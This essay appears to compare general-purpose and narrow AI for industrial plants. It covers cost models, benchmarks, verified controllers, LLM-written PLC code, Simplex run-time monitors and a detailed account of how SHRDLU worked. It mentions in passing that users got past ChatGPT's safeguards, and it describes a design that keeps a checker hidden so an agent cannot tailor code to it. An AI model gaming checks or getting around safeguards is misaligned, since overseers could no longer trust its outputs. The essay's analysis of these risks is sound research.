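The manufacturer would never build the bespoke tools, since each would lose $30,000. Without the general system, staff would do the work. Comparing how accurately general and narrow tools do the same job therefore misses much of this argument, because no narrow tool will ever exist for most of these tasks.

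The gain depends heavily on the cost of checking. The shared cost is $2,000 per task, so the company loses money if checking and set-up cost more than $18,000. Those costs should include the damage from mistakes that checkers miss. Checking is cheap when someone can see at a glance whether a certificate matches an order. If the only way to check a report is to redo the analysis, as Relins and Birks fear, checking could cost more than the system saves.

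For large tasks, however, a bespoke tool can be worth its extra cost. If a task is worth $1 million, a tool that does it only 5% better adds $50,000 of value, which is more than the extra $45,000 it costs compared with a lightly checked general system. Even if general systems take over thousands of small tasks, narrow systems may still do the most valuable ones. Whether general systems create most of the total value then depends on how that value is divided between large and small tasks. In this example, the small tasks are worth $60 million altogether, the same as 60 large ones.

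### Work that nobody can list beforehand

Some work is hard to automate because it consists of dealing with exceptions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour specialisation, but they provide good support for this point. They report that workplace studies have repeatedly found workers, managers and even executives doing more than their assigned tasks. They also cite Polanyi's paradox, that "we can know more than we can tell". A mechanic may recognise a failing bearing by its sound without being able to write down a rule for it.

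Suppose a maintenance office deals with 1,000 unusual events a year. Ten common types account for 600 of them, and the other 400 each happen only once. For example, a supplier changes the thread on a fitting, birds nest on a cooling tower, or two work permits contradict each other. A programmer can write a routine for each common type but can't prepare one for an event no one has thought of. A general-purpose system could start work on such an event as soon as someone described it.

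*FactoryBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems understand industrial machines, suggests how much a narrow tool can leave out. It tried two models that forecast many kinds of measurements and found that such models can attempt only 14% of the test's question types. The other 86% require abilities that no current forecasting model has. This doesn't mean that 86% of a plant's work is beyond narrow tools, because the researchers chose the questions and several narrow tools together might answer more of them. But predicting a machine's next readings is clearly only a small part of understanding it.

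There is also some evidence that broad training helps when conditions differ slightly from those in training. Toyota's fine-tuned models were clearly better than the single-task models on 3 of 16 simulated tasks in ordinary conditions, and on 10 of the 16 when the team changed the conditions. Most success rates fell for both kinds of model after the change, so broad training reduced brittleness but did not remove it.

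Supporters of narrow tools can reply that software should handle the common cases and pass the rest to people. This is a sensible way to run a plant, but it doesn't reduce the cost of handling the exceptions. If exceptions take up most of the staff's time, most of the remaining savings would come from reducing that work.

But general-purpose systems can't be tested in advance on events nobody foresaw, so their mistakes are hardest to predict in the situations where they are most useful. This matters more for an unfamiliar pressure surge, which leaves no time to check the system's suggestion, than for the contradictory permits, where a supervisor can compare the suggestion with both documents.

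### Why tools that act may replace tools that advise

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, once proposed that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which finds and displays good routes but leaves the driving to someone else. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete such tools because people want to be at their destination rather than have good directions to it.

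His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a program takes one minute to recommend new settings for a machine and an operator takes nine minutes to review them. Making the program ten times faster shortens the process only from 10 minutes to 9.1, while removing the review shortens it to one minute. As the program improves, the company has more reason to remove the operator.

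Human reviewers may also stop improving a system's output. Branwen describes chess tournaments in which people played with the help of programs. At first the grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to look at and what to try. A medical trial that analyses results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. Similarly, a program that chooses its next experiment can focus on whatever is still uncertain. He adds that an agent can always do what a tool does by choosing not to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and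 enough time to gain more from its experiments than it loses by running them.

That assumption is hard to meet in a plant, where a bad experiment can ruin a batch or injure someone. An agent also needs permission to act, which gives more power to an attacker who takes it over. Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing together may slow or in places even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the economic pressure to adopt them will always remain.

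His argument supports automatic action more than generality. A flow controller already adjusts its valve twice a second without human approval, so narrow systems in the fast layers of a plant have long had the advantage he describes. People still review decisions mostly in the slower layers. Removing an hour's review from a weekly schedule barely speeds up planning, although it saves an hour of someone's pay. Acting without approval helps agents most in long chains of small office and engineering tasks where each approval causes a delay, provided that they make few enough mistakes.

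### General and specialised models on the same tasks

Recent tests on industrial data mostly involve time-series foundation models, which developers train on many kinds of measurements recorded over time. Users can apply these models to a new machine without further training (zero-shot use). The models work across many machines, but most do only one or two jobs, so the tests show the value of broad training, not of a system that people can ask for anything.

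Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, compared time-series foundation models with small models they fitted to the equipment being monitored. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen abnormal example above a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Small fitted model | General model |
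|---|---|---|
| Spotting simulated jet engines close to failure | 0.957 | 0.731 |
| Detecting faulty pumps by sound | 0.694 | 0.550 |
| Detecting artificial faults in buildings' electricity readings | 0.704 | 0.724 |

The small models performed much better on the engines and pumps, and they needed little data. The pump model learned from just 160 recordings of normal sounds, although its score of 0.694 would still mean many missed faults or false alarms. On the electricity readings, a general model called TimesFM 2.5 made the most accurate forecasts, but it was only slightly better at detecting faults, and it scored lower on another measure that gives more weight to rare faults.

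In the engine test, the general model took about 13 milliseconds to assess one example, while the small model took about 0.3 milliseconds on the same graphics processor. The general model's file was 138 megabytes, 10,000 times larger than the small model's. A maintenance planner wouldn't notice the delay, but the file could be too large for a cheap device attached to a pump.

Wen and Chen did not fine-tune the general models or try the largest ones, so their comparison is somewhat unfair to general models. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-tuning and found that, on unfamiliar real-world data, fine-tuned general models did not consistently outperform small dedicated ones by enough to justify their size and memory use. Without fine-tuning, the general models' performance depended heavily on whether their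 training had included similar data.

A company also cannot simply buy the best general model. *IND-Eval* (2026) compares three newer ones, Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3, on 187 industrial forecasting tasks and finds that their ranking changes with the source of the data. It recommends choosing a model for its intended use. Each new use therefore needs its own test, which adds to the cost per task in the manufacturer's calculation.

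Broad training helps most where a company lacks good data of its own, such as for a new machine or a rare fault, and the benefit can vanish once a good narrow dataset exists. Pooling data from many plants could help with rare faults, but the owners may be unwilling to share. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that combining data makes it easier for a model to link pieces of information and reveal whom they came from, even with privacy protections. A rival might learn a refinery's output from its records. Pooling also lets one malicious contributor corrupt the model for everyone.

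Robot manipulation is the only area here with a direct test of a general-purpose product. *HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) includes 66 simulated tasks for robot hands, such as setting two knobs and placing a lid, and people confirmed that every task was possible. On the 50 tasks that had demonstrations, the best model trained on demonstrations of many tasks succeeded in 29.1% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6, which saw camera images and controlled the palm and fingers without training on the tasks, succeeded in 5.2%. On the other 16 tasks, which had no demonstrations and so better represent unforeseen work, GPT-6 succeeded in 1.9%.

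The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-6 had different inputs, fewer trials and a limit on how often it could choose a new action. Luo and colleagues saw signs in GPT-6's actions that it could plan the tasks, and they suggest giving it a better way to turn plans into finger movements. For now, the argument about unforeseen work is much more convincing for tasks done with documents and software than for manual tasks.

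## The case for using general systems to design and narrow systems to run

General models are most promising for work with documents and code, which includes writing control software. Running a plant is mostly repetitive work that narrow programs already do well. The third position therefore uses general models for design and narrow programs for operation. A general-purpose model writes a control program, tunes it or proposes a change, and engineers check the result. They then install a fixed program that the model can no longer alter. A mistake by the model does not affect the plant if someone catches it before installation.

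This could make custom tools worth building again. In the manufacturer's example, nobody would build a $50,000 tool for a task worth $20,000. If a general model could write the tool and engineers could check it for $10,000 in total, the company would gain $10,000 and still end up with a narrow program. The gain depends on how well and how cheaply engineers can check what the model writes.

### World model, specification and verifier

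Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general theory of such checks. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a safety-critical system, because testers may miss a serious fault. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The authors want a quantitative guarantee instead, which requires three components:

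- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

For a storage tank, the world model might be an equation for how the level responds to the valves, with a range of possible outflows. The specification might be that the level never exceeds 95%. The verifier would try to prove that the controller meets this specification for every outflow in the range. Without a world model, the verifier could only prove facts about the controller's outputs, such as that the controller never opens a valve beyond 80%.

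The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide. For verifiers, improvised testing is level 1 of 10, a sound limit on the probability of failure is level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read is level 10. Strong guarantees need at least level 8. For specifications, a rule in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets is level 2 of 7, and a handwritten formal rule about a limited property is level 3. A level 7 specification would cover everything people might want in every context.

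Industrial control is a favourable case because engineers routinely write safety specifications for automatic controllers, and they can often write the world model by hand if they know or control the surroundings. Defining "harmful advice" for a chatbot is much harder. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the controller was made or whether people can read it, so a neural network can be verified even if people can't inspect how it works.

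However, the guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a controller that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts twice a second takes 172,800 steps a day. Even if ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only about an 84% chance of safety for one day and 18% for ten. The plant would probably be much safer than that, since a wrong prediction need not cause an accident, but the proof would not show it. The authors reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This makes false assumptions easier to find, but engineers still have to check for them.

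### What became of Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting some of these ideas into practice in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple initially led. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes an early stage, in which nine teams were to develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA also planned to fund specialised AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools, and a second round of projects on physical equipment.

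It has since dropped both plans. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the abilities a specialist team would have developed. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into the tools. It later cancelled the second round of projects on physical equipment, but existing projects will run to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser.

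The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA is still inviting proposals, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team and the next deadline on 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, still lists industrial process control and water treatment as possible applications, but the programme ends in late 2027.

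She has good reasons to start with software. In an earlier US military programme, testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and the formally verified components withstood them. Writing proofs takes much more effort as systems grow, and AI might reduce that effort. ARIA's change of plan therefore supports using general models for design. However, the programme will now produce less evidence on whether guarantees work for physical equipment, such as pipes that foul and valves that stick.

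### From plain language to controller code

Researchers have already tried this division of labour on the programs that run in programmable logic controllers (PLCs). *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two early systems: LLM4PLC, from 2024, which combines a language model with a compiler, a model checker and guidance from the user, and Agents4PLC, which divides the work among several agents. A model checker searches a program's reachable states for any that break a stated rule.

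Suppose an engineer writes that a pump must never run while its inlet valve is closed. A pipeline of this kind would work as follows:

1. The language model writes the program in Structured Text, a standard programming language for PLCs. An engineer or another model writes the requirement as a formal property: in every state the program can reach, if the pump is on, the valve is open.
2. The compiler tries to build the program. If it finds a misspelt variable, it returns the error and the line number, and the language model corrects the program.
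3. The model checker looks for a reachable state in which the pump is on and the valve is closed.
4. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that leads to that state. The valve might close while the pump is running, for instance, and the program might stop the pump one scan (one cycle of the PLC) too late.
5. The language model uses the counterexample to revise the program. The compiler and model checker then start again, because a repair can introduce new errors.
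6. Once the program passes, an engineer reviews and installs it.

SemaPLC, a successor from August 2026, replaces the model checker in this loop with tests on a running controller. The agent forces inputs, compares the outputs with the expected ones and repairs the program, making at most two repair attempts per check. After any edit, earlier passes no longer count. Tu and colleagues kept the model checker for the final evaluation so that the agent could not tailor its program to it.

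*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, CycleGen, which generates several programs, repairs those that don't compile and chooses one using tests that a language model wrote separately. The final evaluation compares the chosen program's outputs with those of a hidden reference program after every scan.

| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | Average result | Who wrote the requirements |
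|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, separate blocks of code | 117 | Meeting at least 80% of the formal properties | 72.6% of tasks (best rival 63.9%) | Taken from Agents4PLC, then corrected by engineers |
| Tu and colleagues, code within a project | 65 | Matching sampled outputs of a reference program | 52.2 points out of 100 (best rival 31.4) | Adapted from ten descriptions of industrial plants |
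| Chen and colleagues | 301 | Matching a reference program after every scan | 83.3% of tasks (74.6% without CycleGen) | Existing requirements, or language-model drafts from existing code, reviewed by two engineers |

The results can't be compared across rows because the tasks and standards differ. The 80% threshold is lenient for a plant, since a program could break one safety property in five and still pass. But Tu and colleagues count a property as failed if the model checker can't determine whether it holds, which lowers the scores.

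No plant could install programs that fail this often without checking them. But under the mixed position, a faulty program that fails its check only wastes time. The danger is a faulty program that passes, so the quality of the check matters more than the pass rate.

Chen and colleagues show how easily a weak check can miss a fault. One task was to program a shift register, a row of stored bits that all move one place when a new bit enters. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a program that stored the new bit before moving the old ones, so the new bit spread through the whole row. When a 0 entered 1111, the result should have been 0111 but was 0000. The program compiled, and a reset two scans later made its outputs correct again.

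In one part of the study, checking only the last scan would have missed 98 of 157 faulty programs, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. Without CycleGen, the models' success rate fell from 87% on tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines to 49% on those with more than 80, and most industrial projects are longer than 80 lines.

A program can match another program's outputs on a limited set of inputs and still run a machine badly. *PLCWorld* (2026) therefore tests generated programs on a simulated plant, where a wrong output can move a workpiece to the wrong place and limit what the program can do next.

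### Handing control to a simpler controller

Some controllers, such as a large neural network that runs a reactor, are too complex to verify before installation. Run-time assurance lets a plant use one by adding a simple, trusted backup controller and a monitor that switches between the two. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. Dalrymple and colleagues include a version in their design for a self-driving car, in which the backup system has to meet only a smaller core specification. Ammann describes certifying the main controller, monitor and backup as one system.

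The monitor must switch from the complex controller to the simple one before the plant reaches a limit. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the plant within its limits, despite any disturbance the engineers have allowed for. At each check, the monitor switches unless every state the plant could reach before the next check is in R.

Suppose the level in the tank, which must not exceed 95%, can rise by at most 2 percentage points a second. The simple controller closes the inlet valve, which takes 4 seconds. The flow falls steadily during that time, so the level rises by at most another 4 points, and the simple controller can take over safely at any level up to 91%. If the monitor checks once a second, the level could rise by 2 points before the next check, so the monitor has to switch to the simple controller whenever it reads more than 89%.

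The simple controller could take over in any state in R, so engineers have to prove that it can recover from all of them, including states that never occur in normal running. If the monitor didn't switch control until the level reached 94%, the simple controller would close the valve as designed, but the level could still reach 98%.

This safety margin keeps the complex controller out of the 6 points just below the limit, even when it could operate there safely. Checking ten times a second would raise the switching level to 90.8%, and a faster valve would raise it further. The plant also loses production whenever the monitor switches, because a tank with a closed inlet receives no feed. If the most profitable operating point is near the limit, these losses could cancel the benefit of the complex controller.

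The safe response is not always simple, either. A backup for Rathwell's polyethylene reactor, for example, would have to do more than shut it down, and a more complex backup is harder to verify. The monitor also protects only the properties it checks, so a complex controller could ruin every batch while keeping the level below 89%.

Software agents often have a weaker safeguard. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes agents that propose an action in a fixed format and carry it out only if it passes format and permission checks. These checks would stop a command to a valve that doesn't exist, but they would not stop a properly formatted command to open the wrong valve unless they also included a model of the plant.

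### Cheap to check, expensive to specify

Design work may suit general models because people can often recognise a good result without being able to say how to produce it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this asymmetry. Earlier automation required people to codify a task in detail. With AI agents, the authors argue, a company can safely automate task i if and only if

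c_A(i) < w and c_H(i) < B

Here c_A(i) is the cost of automating the task, w is the wage of the person who would otherwise do it, c_H(i) is the cost of having a person verify the result, and B is the most the company would pay for verification. The rule applies even if c_spec(i), the cost of fully specifying the task, is infinite. One of the paper's examples is a mathematical proof, which people can check without knowing how the AI found it.

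They calculate the cost of verification as

c_H(i) = w · t_fb(i) / S_nm

where t_fb(i) is the time until the outcome shows whether the result was right, and S_nm is the checker's stock of experience. Suppose w is $100 an hour and S_nm is 2. If a four-hour simulation would reveal a fault in a control program, verification costs $200. If a badly chosen operating temperature causes corrosion that appears only after 4,000 hours, verification costs $200,000. The formula charges for the whole wait, not just the hours of inspection, because someone remains liable for an undetected error.

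The term "Runaway Risk Zone" describes tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Companies are tempted to automate these tasks anyway and leave the results unchecked. It is safer to have a general model write a control program that can be tested in a good simulator than a 20-year maintenance strategy, even if the model writes both equally fluently.

The asymmetry doesn't remove the need for a specification in the sense that Dalrymple and colleagues use. Catalini and colleagues use c_spec for something different, the cost of codifying the task. No one has to explain how to write the pump program, but someone has to supply the rule about the valve. El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that some tasks are too complex for anyone to write such rules. A general model is much less useful for those tasks unless people can judge the result by eye.

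An affordable check may miss too many faults. Checking every fifth scan costs less than checking them all and could bring c_H(i) below B, but it would have missed more than a fifth of the faulty programs in Chen and colleagues' test. The economic rule works only if c_H(i) is the cost of a check good enough to find the faults that matter.

### When one system writes both the code and the specification

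A model checker compares a program with a specification, so it can't detect a mistake that appears in both. Suppose a pump must stop when the pressure reaches 8 bar, measured from a vacuum, but a language model assumes this means 8 bar above atmospheric pressure, which is about 9 bar from a vacuum. If it writes both the program and the specification on that assumption, the model checker will prove that the program meets the specification, but the pump won't stop until the pressure is about 1 bar too high.

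A second AI system is useful as a checker only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a writer and a checker each misread 5% of requirements, they will both misread 0.25% of them if their mistakes are independent, but 5% if they always misread the same ones. Catalini and colleagues warn that companies could mistake this kind of checking for real verification, since it is cheap and makes more work appear verified. CycleGen writes its tests separately from its code, which should prevent some shared mistakes, but two copies of a model may still misunderstand a sentence in the same way.

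People make mistakes in specifications too. Tu and colleagues had PLC engineers audit the 117 Agents4PLC tasks, and the engineers found defects such as wrong constants and contradictions in the marking criteria for 43 of them. Researchers had been using these criteria to decide whether generated programs were correct.

Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. ARIA is funding tools to help them find edge cases and hidden assumptions. Auditing the specification is a sensible use of an engineer's time, since the rule about the pump and valve is one line long and the program may be hundreds of lines. But a reviewer can spot a wrong rule more easily than a missing one, and the model checker will never produce a counterexample for a hazard that nobody listed.

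Checking could also become the slowest step. Suppose an engineer spends 25 hours writing a control program and 15 hours checking it. If a language model cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from 40 hours to 16, and even a model that wrote the program instantly would save only one more hour. But if the engineer needs 30 hours to check the unfamiliar code, the total is 31 hours and most of the saving disappears. Tu and colleagues report that their agent cut development time by an average of 45% in internal projects at KUKA, a robot maker that employs several of them. This is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own reports, not a controlled trial.

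The cost of verification may rise over time. Catalini and colleagues argue that people learn to verify work by first doing it themselves. If language models write all the routine PLC programs, junior engineers will get less practice and S_nm will fall. In the formula, halving S_nm doubles the cost of verification at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues propose simulated practice as a replacement, which would add to the cost of automation.

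Finally, this division of labour does little for the maintenance office's 400 one-off events, because many would be over before anyone had written and verified a program for them. The company would still need people to handle them, or a general system that could help while the plant was running.

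## How SHRDLU worked

SHRDLU could carry out requests that nobody had listed beforehand, because its author had described everything a request could be about. Its world contained five blocks, three pyramids, a box, a table and a robot hand. Researchers call this a microworld, a small artificial domain in which the program has a record of every relevant object and relation. A user typed English sentences on a teletype, and the program either printed an answer or moved the objects on a screen.

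SHRDLU's robot was only a moving picture. Winograd explains in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* that he did not write the program for any particular use with a real robot. He was studying language, and he believed that nobody could explain how people understand it by studying grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world separately.

Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, a revised version of his doctoral thesis, gives an example of an ambiguous pronoun. If city councillors refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" fear violence, "they" refers to the councillors. If the councillors refuse because "they" advocate revolution, it refers to the women. The two sentences have the same grammar, so a reader has to use some knowledge of councillors and revolutionaries to work out who "they" are.

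Because no one could give a program everything people know about the world, Winograd chose a tiny part of it and described that part in depth. The program had a vocabulary of about 200 words. He wanted a person who knew nothing about its grammar to be able to type any reasonable sentence using those words and get a suitable response. The program took 5 to 20 seconds to respond to a sentence.

The program combined three kinds of knowledge: English grammar, word meanings, and facts and methods concerning the blocks. Winograd wrote most of this knowledge as procedures, or step-by-step instructions, whereas earlier programs used lists of rules and patterns.

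### Grammar written as programs

A linguist might write a rule that a noun phrase consists of a determiner, such as "the", followed by a noun. Winograd turned rules like this into instructions. To find a noun phrase, the program looked for a determiner and then a noun. He designed a programming language called PROGRAMMAR for writing these instructions. The grammar had one program for each main unit of a sentence, such as the clause or the noun group, and the programs could call one another.

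Winograd illustrates the method with a simplified grammar and sentences such as "the giraffe eats the apple". The sentence program first calls the noun-phrase program, which finds "the" and "giraffe". It then calls the verb-phrase program, which finds "eats". The dictionary lists "eats" as a verb that takes an object, so the verb-phrase program calls the noun-phrase program again, which finds "the apple". No words are left over, so the sentence is acceptable. The programs also record features such as singular and plural. Given a sentence that began "the giraffes eats", the verb-phrase program would compare the verb with the noun before it, find that they disagreed, and reject the sentence.

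SHRDLU's real grammar covered much more than this. Its noun-group program could accept a determiner, an ordinal, a number, several adjectives, several nouns used as labels, a main noun and then qualifying phrases, as in "the first three big red fire hydrant covers without handles".

Procedures were especially useful for words that can appear almost anywhere, such as "and". When the parser, which worked out grammatical structure, reached "and", it paused and ran a separate program to look for another unit like the one it had just found. In "the giraffe ate the apples and peaches", the last unit before "and" is the noun "apples", so the program looks for another noun and finds "peaches". In "the giraffe ate the apples and drank the vodka", the search for a noun fails, so the program tries larger units until it matches "drank the vodka" with "ate the apples".

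The grammar also recorded whether a sentence had the form of a statement, a command or a question, an approach Winograd took from the linguist Michael Halliday. The program could still treat a sentence in the form of a question as a command. When a user's request to stack up some blocks began with "will you please", the program stacked them.

### Word meanings as small programs

Each word's definition was also a program, which ran when the parser reached a suitable point in the sentence. The definition of "cube" classified cubes broadly as rectangular things that the hand could move, and specified how to recognise one: a block whose sides were all equal.

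The categories let the program reject nonsense quickly. "Pick up" needed an animate subject and the dictionary marked tables as inanimate, so when a user asked whether the table could pick up blocks, the program answered "no". The categories also helped it choose between meanings. If a box "contains" a cube, the cube is inside it, but if a stack "contains" a cube, the cube is part of the stack. Following its definition of "contain", the program chose the second meaning whenever the subject was something built out of other objects, such as a stack, pile or row.

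Other definitions had to use more of the sentence. The definition of "pick up" had to check whether the object was singular or plural. When told to pick up a red block, the program grasped it and raised the hand, but when told to pick up all the toys, it put them away in the box. The definition of "one" had to search what the user had already typed. In "a big red block and a little one", "a little one" means a little red block, so the definition had to keep the colour and drop the size.

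### Facts, goals and backtracking

The program started with a complete list of statements about the scene instead of observing it through a camera. The list included (COLOR-OF B1 RED), meaning that object B1 is red, and (SUPPORT B1 B2), meaning that B2 rests on B1. These statements were correct because the scene on the screen was drawn from the program's data. An industrial plant has no list that is guaranteed to be correct, because its sensors can drift.

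To reason about the statements, the program used Micro-Planner, a partial version of PLANNER, a language Carl Hewitt had designed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Description and Theoretical Analysis (Using Schemata) of PLANNER* explains that a PLANNER program can assert a statement and later withdraw it when the world changes. SHRDLU needed this because its hand kept moving blocks. A programmer can also state a goal and have PLANNER search for a way to satisfy it.

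Winograd shows how this worked with the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid". The program turned it into five goals:

1. X1 is a block.
2. X1 is red.
3. The sides of X1 are equal.
4. X2 is a pyramid.
5. X1 supports X2.

X1 and X2 stand for objects that the program has yet to choose. It tried the goals in order. Whenever one failed, it automatically returned to the last point at which it had chosen an object and chose a different one. Programmers call this backtracking. Suppose the scene contains a green cube A with a pyramid D on it, a tall red block B with nothing on it, and a red cube C with a pyramid E on it. The search could then go like this:

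| Attempt | X1 | X2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | not yet chosen | Goal 2 fails because A is green |
| 2 | B | not yet chosen | Goal 3 fails because B is not a cube |
| 3 | C | D | Goal 5 fails because D is on A |
| 4 | C | E | All five goals succeed |

After the third attempt, the program keeps C and tries a different pyramid, because the pyramid was its most recent choice. Micro-Planner supplied the loops and tests that a programmer would have to write out in most languages, so the program for a phrase was about as short as the phrase.

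The program could use the same five goals to find the object to move when carrying out a command, or to find the answer to a question. If it fixed X1 in advance, it could use them to test whether a particular object fitted the description. It could also combine goals to handle words such as "every". To check that a block supported every pyramid, it searched for a pyramid that the block did not support. If it found none, the block fitted the description.

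A user could add some facts in English. In one version of the dialogue, the user said they owned every block that wasn't red but nothing that supported a pyramid. SHRDLU turned this statement into new procedures for working out what the user owned. When asked whether the user owned the box, it answered "no", because the box contained a pyramid and the program treated a box as supporting its contents.

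The program accepted claims about ownership because it had no other information about who owned what, but it checked claims about position against its own records. When the user said that five blocks had been to the left of the box at an earlier moment, it replied that there had been only four and listed them.

### From grasping a block to explaining why

Some procedures changed the scene. In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974), Winograd traces what happens when the program has to grasp one object, B1, while its hand is holding another, B2. The GRASP procedure first checks that B1 is something the hand can move, and then whether the hand is already holding it. Next it checks whether the hand is holding anything else. It finds B2 and sets up a new goal of getting rid of it. That goal creates another, and so on until the program reaches a movement of the hand:

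| Goal | What it does | Why the program set it up |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP B1 | Takes hold of B1 | To carry out the user's request |
| GET-RID-OF B2 | Frees the hand | To grasp B1 |
| PUTON B2 TABLE1 | Places B2 on the table | To get rid of B2 |
| PUT B2 (453 201 0) | Places B2 at an empty spot | To put B2 on the table |
| MOVEHAND (553 301 100) | Moves the hand | To put B2 at that spot |

The numbers in brackets are coordinates. The hand holds objects at the centre of the top, so the hand's position differs from the block's. The difference of 100 in each direction would fit a block 200 units wide, 200 deep and 100 high.

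The user did not mention B2 and may not have known that the hand was holding anything. The program had agency because it worked out that it had to put B2 down, where to put it and how to move the hand there.

SHRDLU used the same chain of goals to explain its actions. When the user asked why it had done something, it looked up the goal directly above that action and described that goal in English. If the user asked why it had put B2 on the table, it would answer that it did so to get rid of B2. If the user then asked why it had got rid of B2, it would go up one more step and answer that it did so to grasp B1, which it would describe by size, colour and shape.

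In a longer example from the published dialogue, the user asked for a stack of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. One of the red blocks was a cube with a small green pyramid on top, so the program moved the pyramid out of the way. Later the user asked why it had picked up the pyramid, and it answered "to get rid of it". The user kept asking why, and each answer gave the goal one level higher. The program had got rid of the pyramid to clean off the red cube, had cleaned off the cube to put it on a large green one, and had put it there to build the stack. When the user asked why it had built the stack, which was the top-level goal, it answered "because you asked me to".

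When asked a question beginning with "how", the program moved down the chain and listed the goals directly below the one it was asked about. For the stack, it described putting down each of the three objects in turn and letting go of it.

SHRDLU drew these answers from the same goals that had produced its movements, so it could not invent a reason afterwards. It also checked that an event had happened before explaining it. When the user asked why it had dropped a certain block, it found no record of doing so and replied that it could not explain an event that had not occurred.

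However, SHRDLU's explanations covered only part of what it did. Winograd says the program kept selected parts of the tree of goals. Its answers gave the purpose of an action but not the reason for choosing one object over another. For example, the program built the stack using a green cube that had nothing on it. Repeated "why" questions would reveal that it had moved the cube to build the stack, but not why it had picked that cube.

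### Using the scene to interpret a sentence

SHRDLU used its three kinds of knowledge together rather than one after another. As soon as the parser had found part of a sentence, it called the programs for meaning to check whether that part made sense, and these programs could search the facts about the scene. The results then guided the rest of the parsing.

Winograd's best example is the command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". The grammar allows two readings. The user may want the program to put the blue pyramid that is on the block into the box, or to put the blue pyramid on the block that is in the box.

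The parser first tried "the blue pyramid on the block" as a description of one object. The word "the" implies that a particular object of this kind exists, so the program searched its facts for a blue pyramid standing on a block. It found none, so the parser shortened the description to "the blue pyramid" and then read "on the block in the box" as the place to put it. If a blue pyramid had been standing on a block at that moment, the first description would have passed this test.

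The program's actions therefore depended on the scene as well as the sentence. The program could still be deterministic, because the scene was part of its internal state. But a person reading a command in a log could not tell what the program would do without also knowing where everything was. A plant operator would have the same difficulty with an instruction such as "close the valve on the tank that is filling".

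The program also used the earlier conversation to interpret phrases. There were three pyramids, so when a user told it to grasp "the pyramid" near the start of the dialogue, it replied that it didn't understand which one the user meant. A little later it listed the contents of the box, which included the blue pyramid. When the user next asked what was supporting "the pyramid", it interpreted the phrase as referring to the blue one.

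SHRDLU interpreted the word "it" partly by assuming that users don't ask questions they can already answer. Suppose someone asks whether there is a block on a green table and then asks what colour it is. "It" must mean the block, because the user has just given the colour of the table. If the first question had been about a green block on a table, "it" would mean the table. The program checked whether the user could answer a question from something they had already typed, and if so, it looked for another interpretation.

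These rules of thumb sometimes did not settle the meaning, and the program could then state the meaning it had assumed or ask the user. When a user wanted to know how many things were "on top of" green cubes, it asked whether this meant directly on the surface or anywhere above. Winograd had written both meanings into the definition of "on", so the program could ask about an ambiguity only where he had foreseen the possible meanings.

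### How a new word became a building plan

Near the end of the dialogue, the user begins to ask about a "steeple". The program interrupts at that word because it isn't in its dictionary. The user then defines it as "a stack which contains two green cubes and a pyramid".

The program added this definition to its dictionary in the same form as its other words. When asked whether there were any steeples, it used the definition as a test, found nothing that fitted and answered "no". The user then typed "build one". The program took "one" to mean a steeple and used the same definition as a goal. It first cleared a red cube and two pyramids off one of the large green cubes, then stacked the two green cubes and a tall red pyramid.

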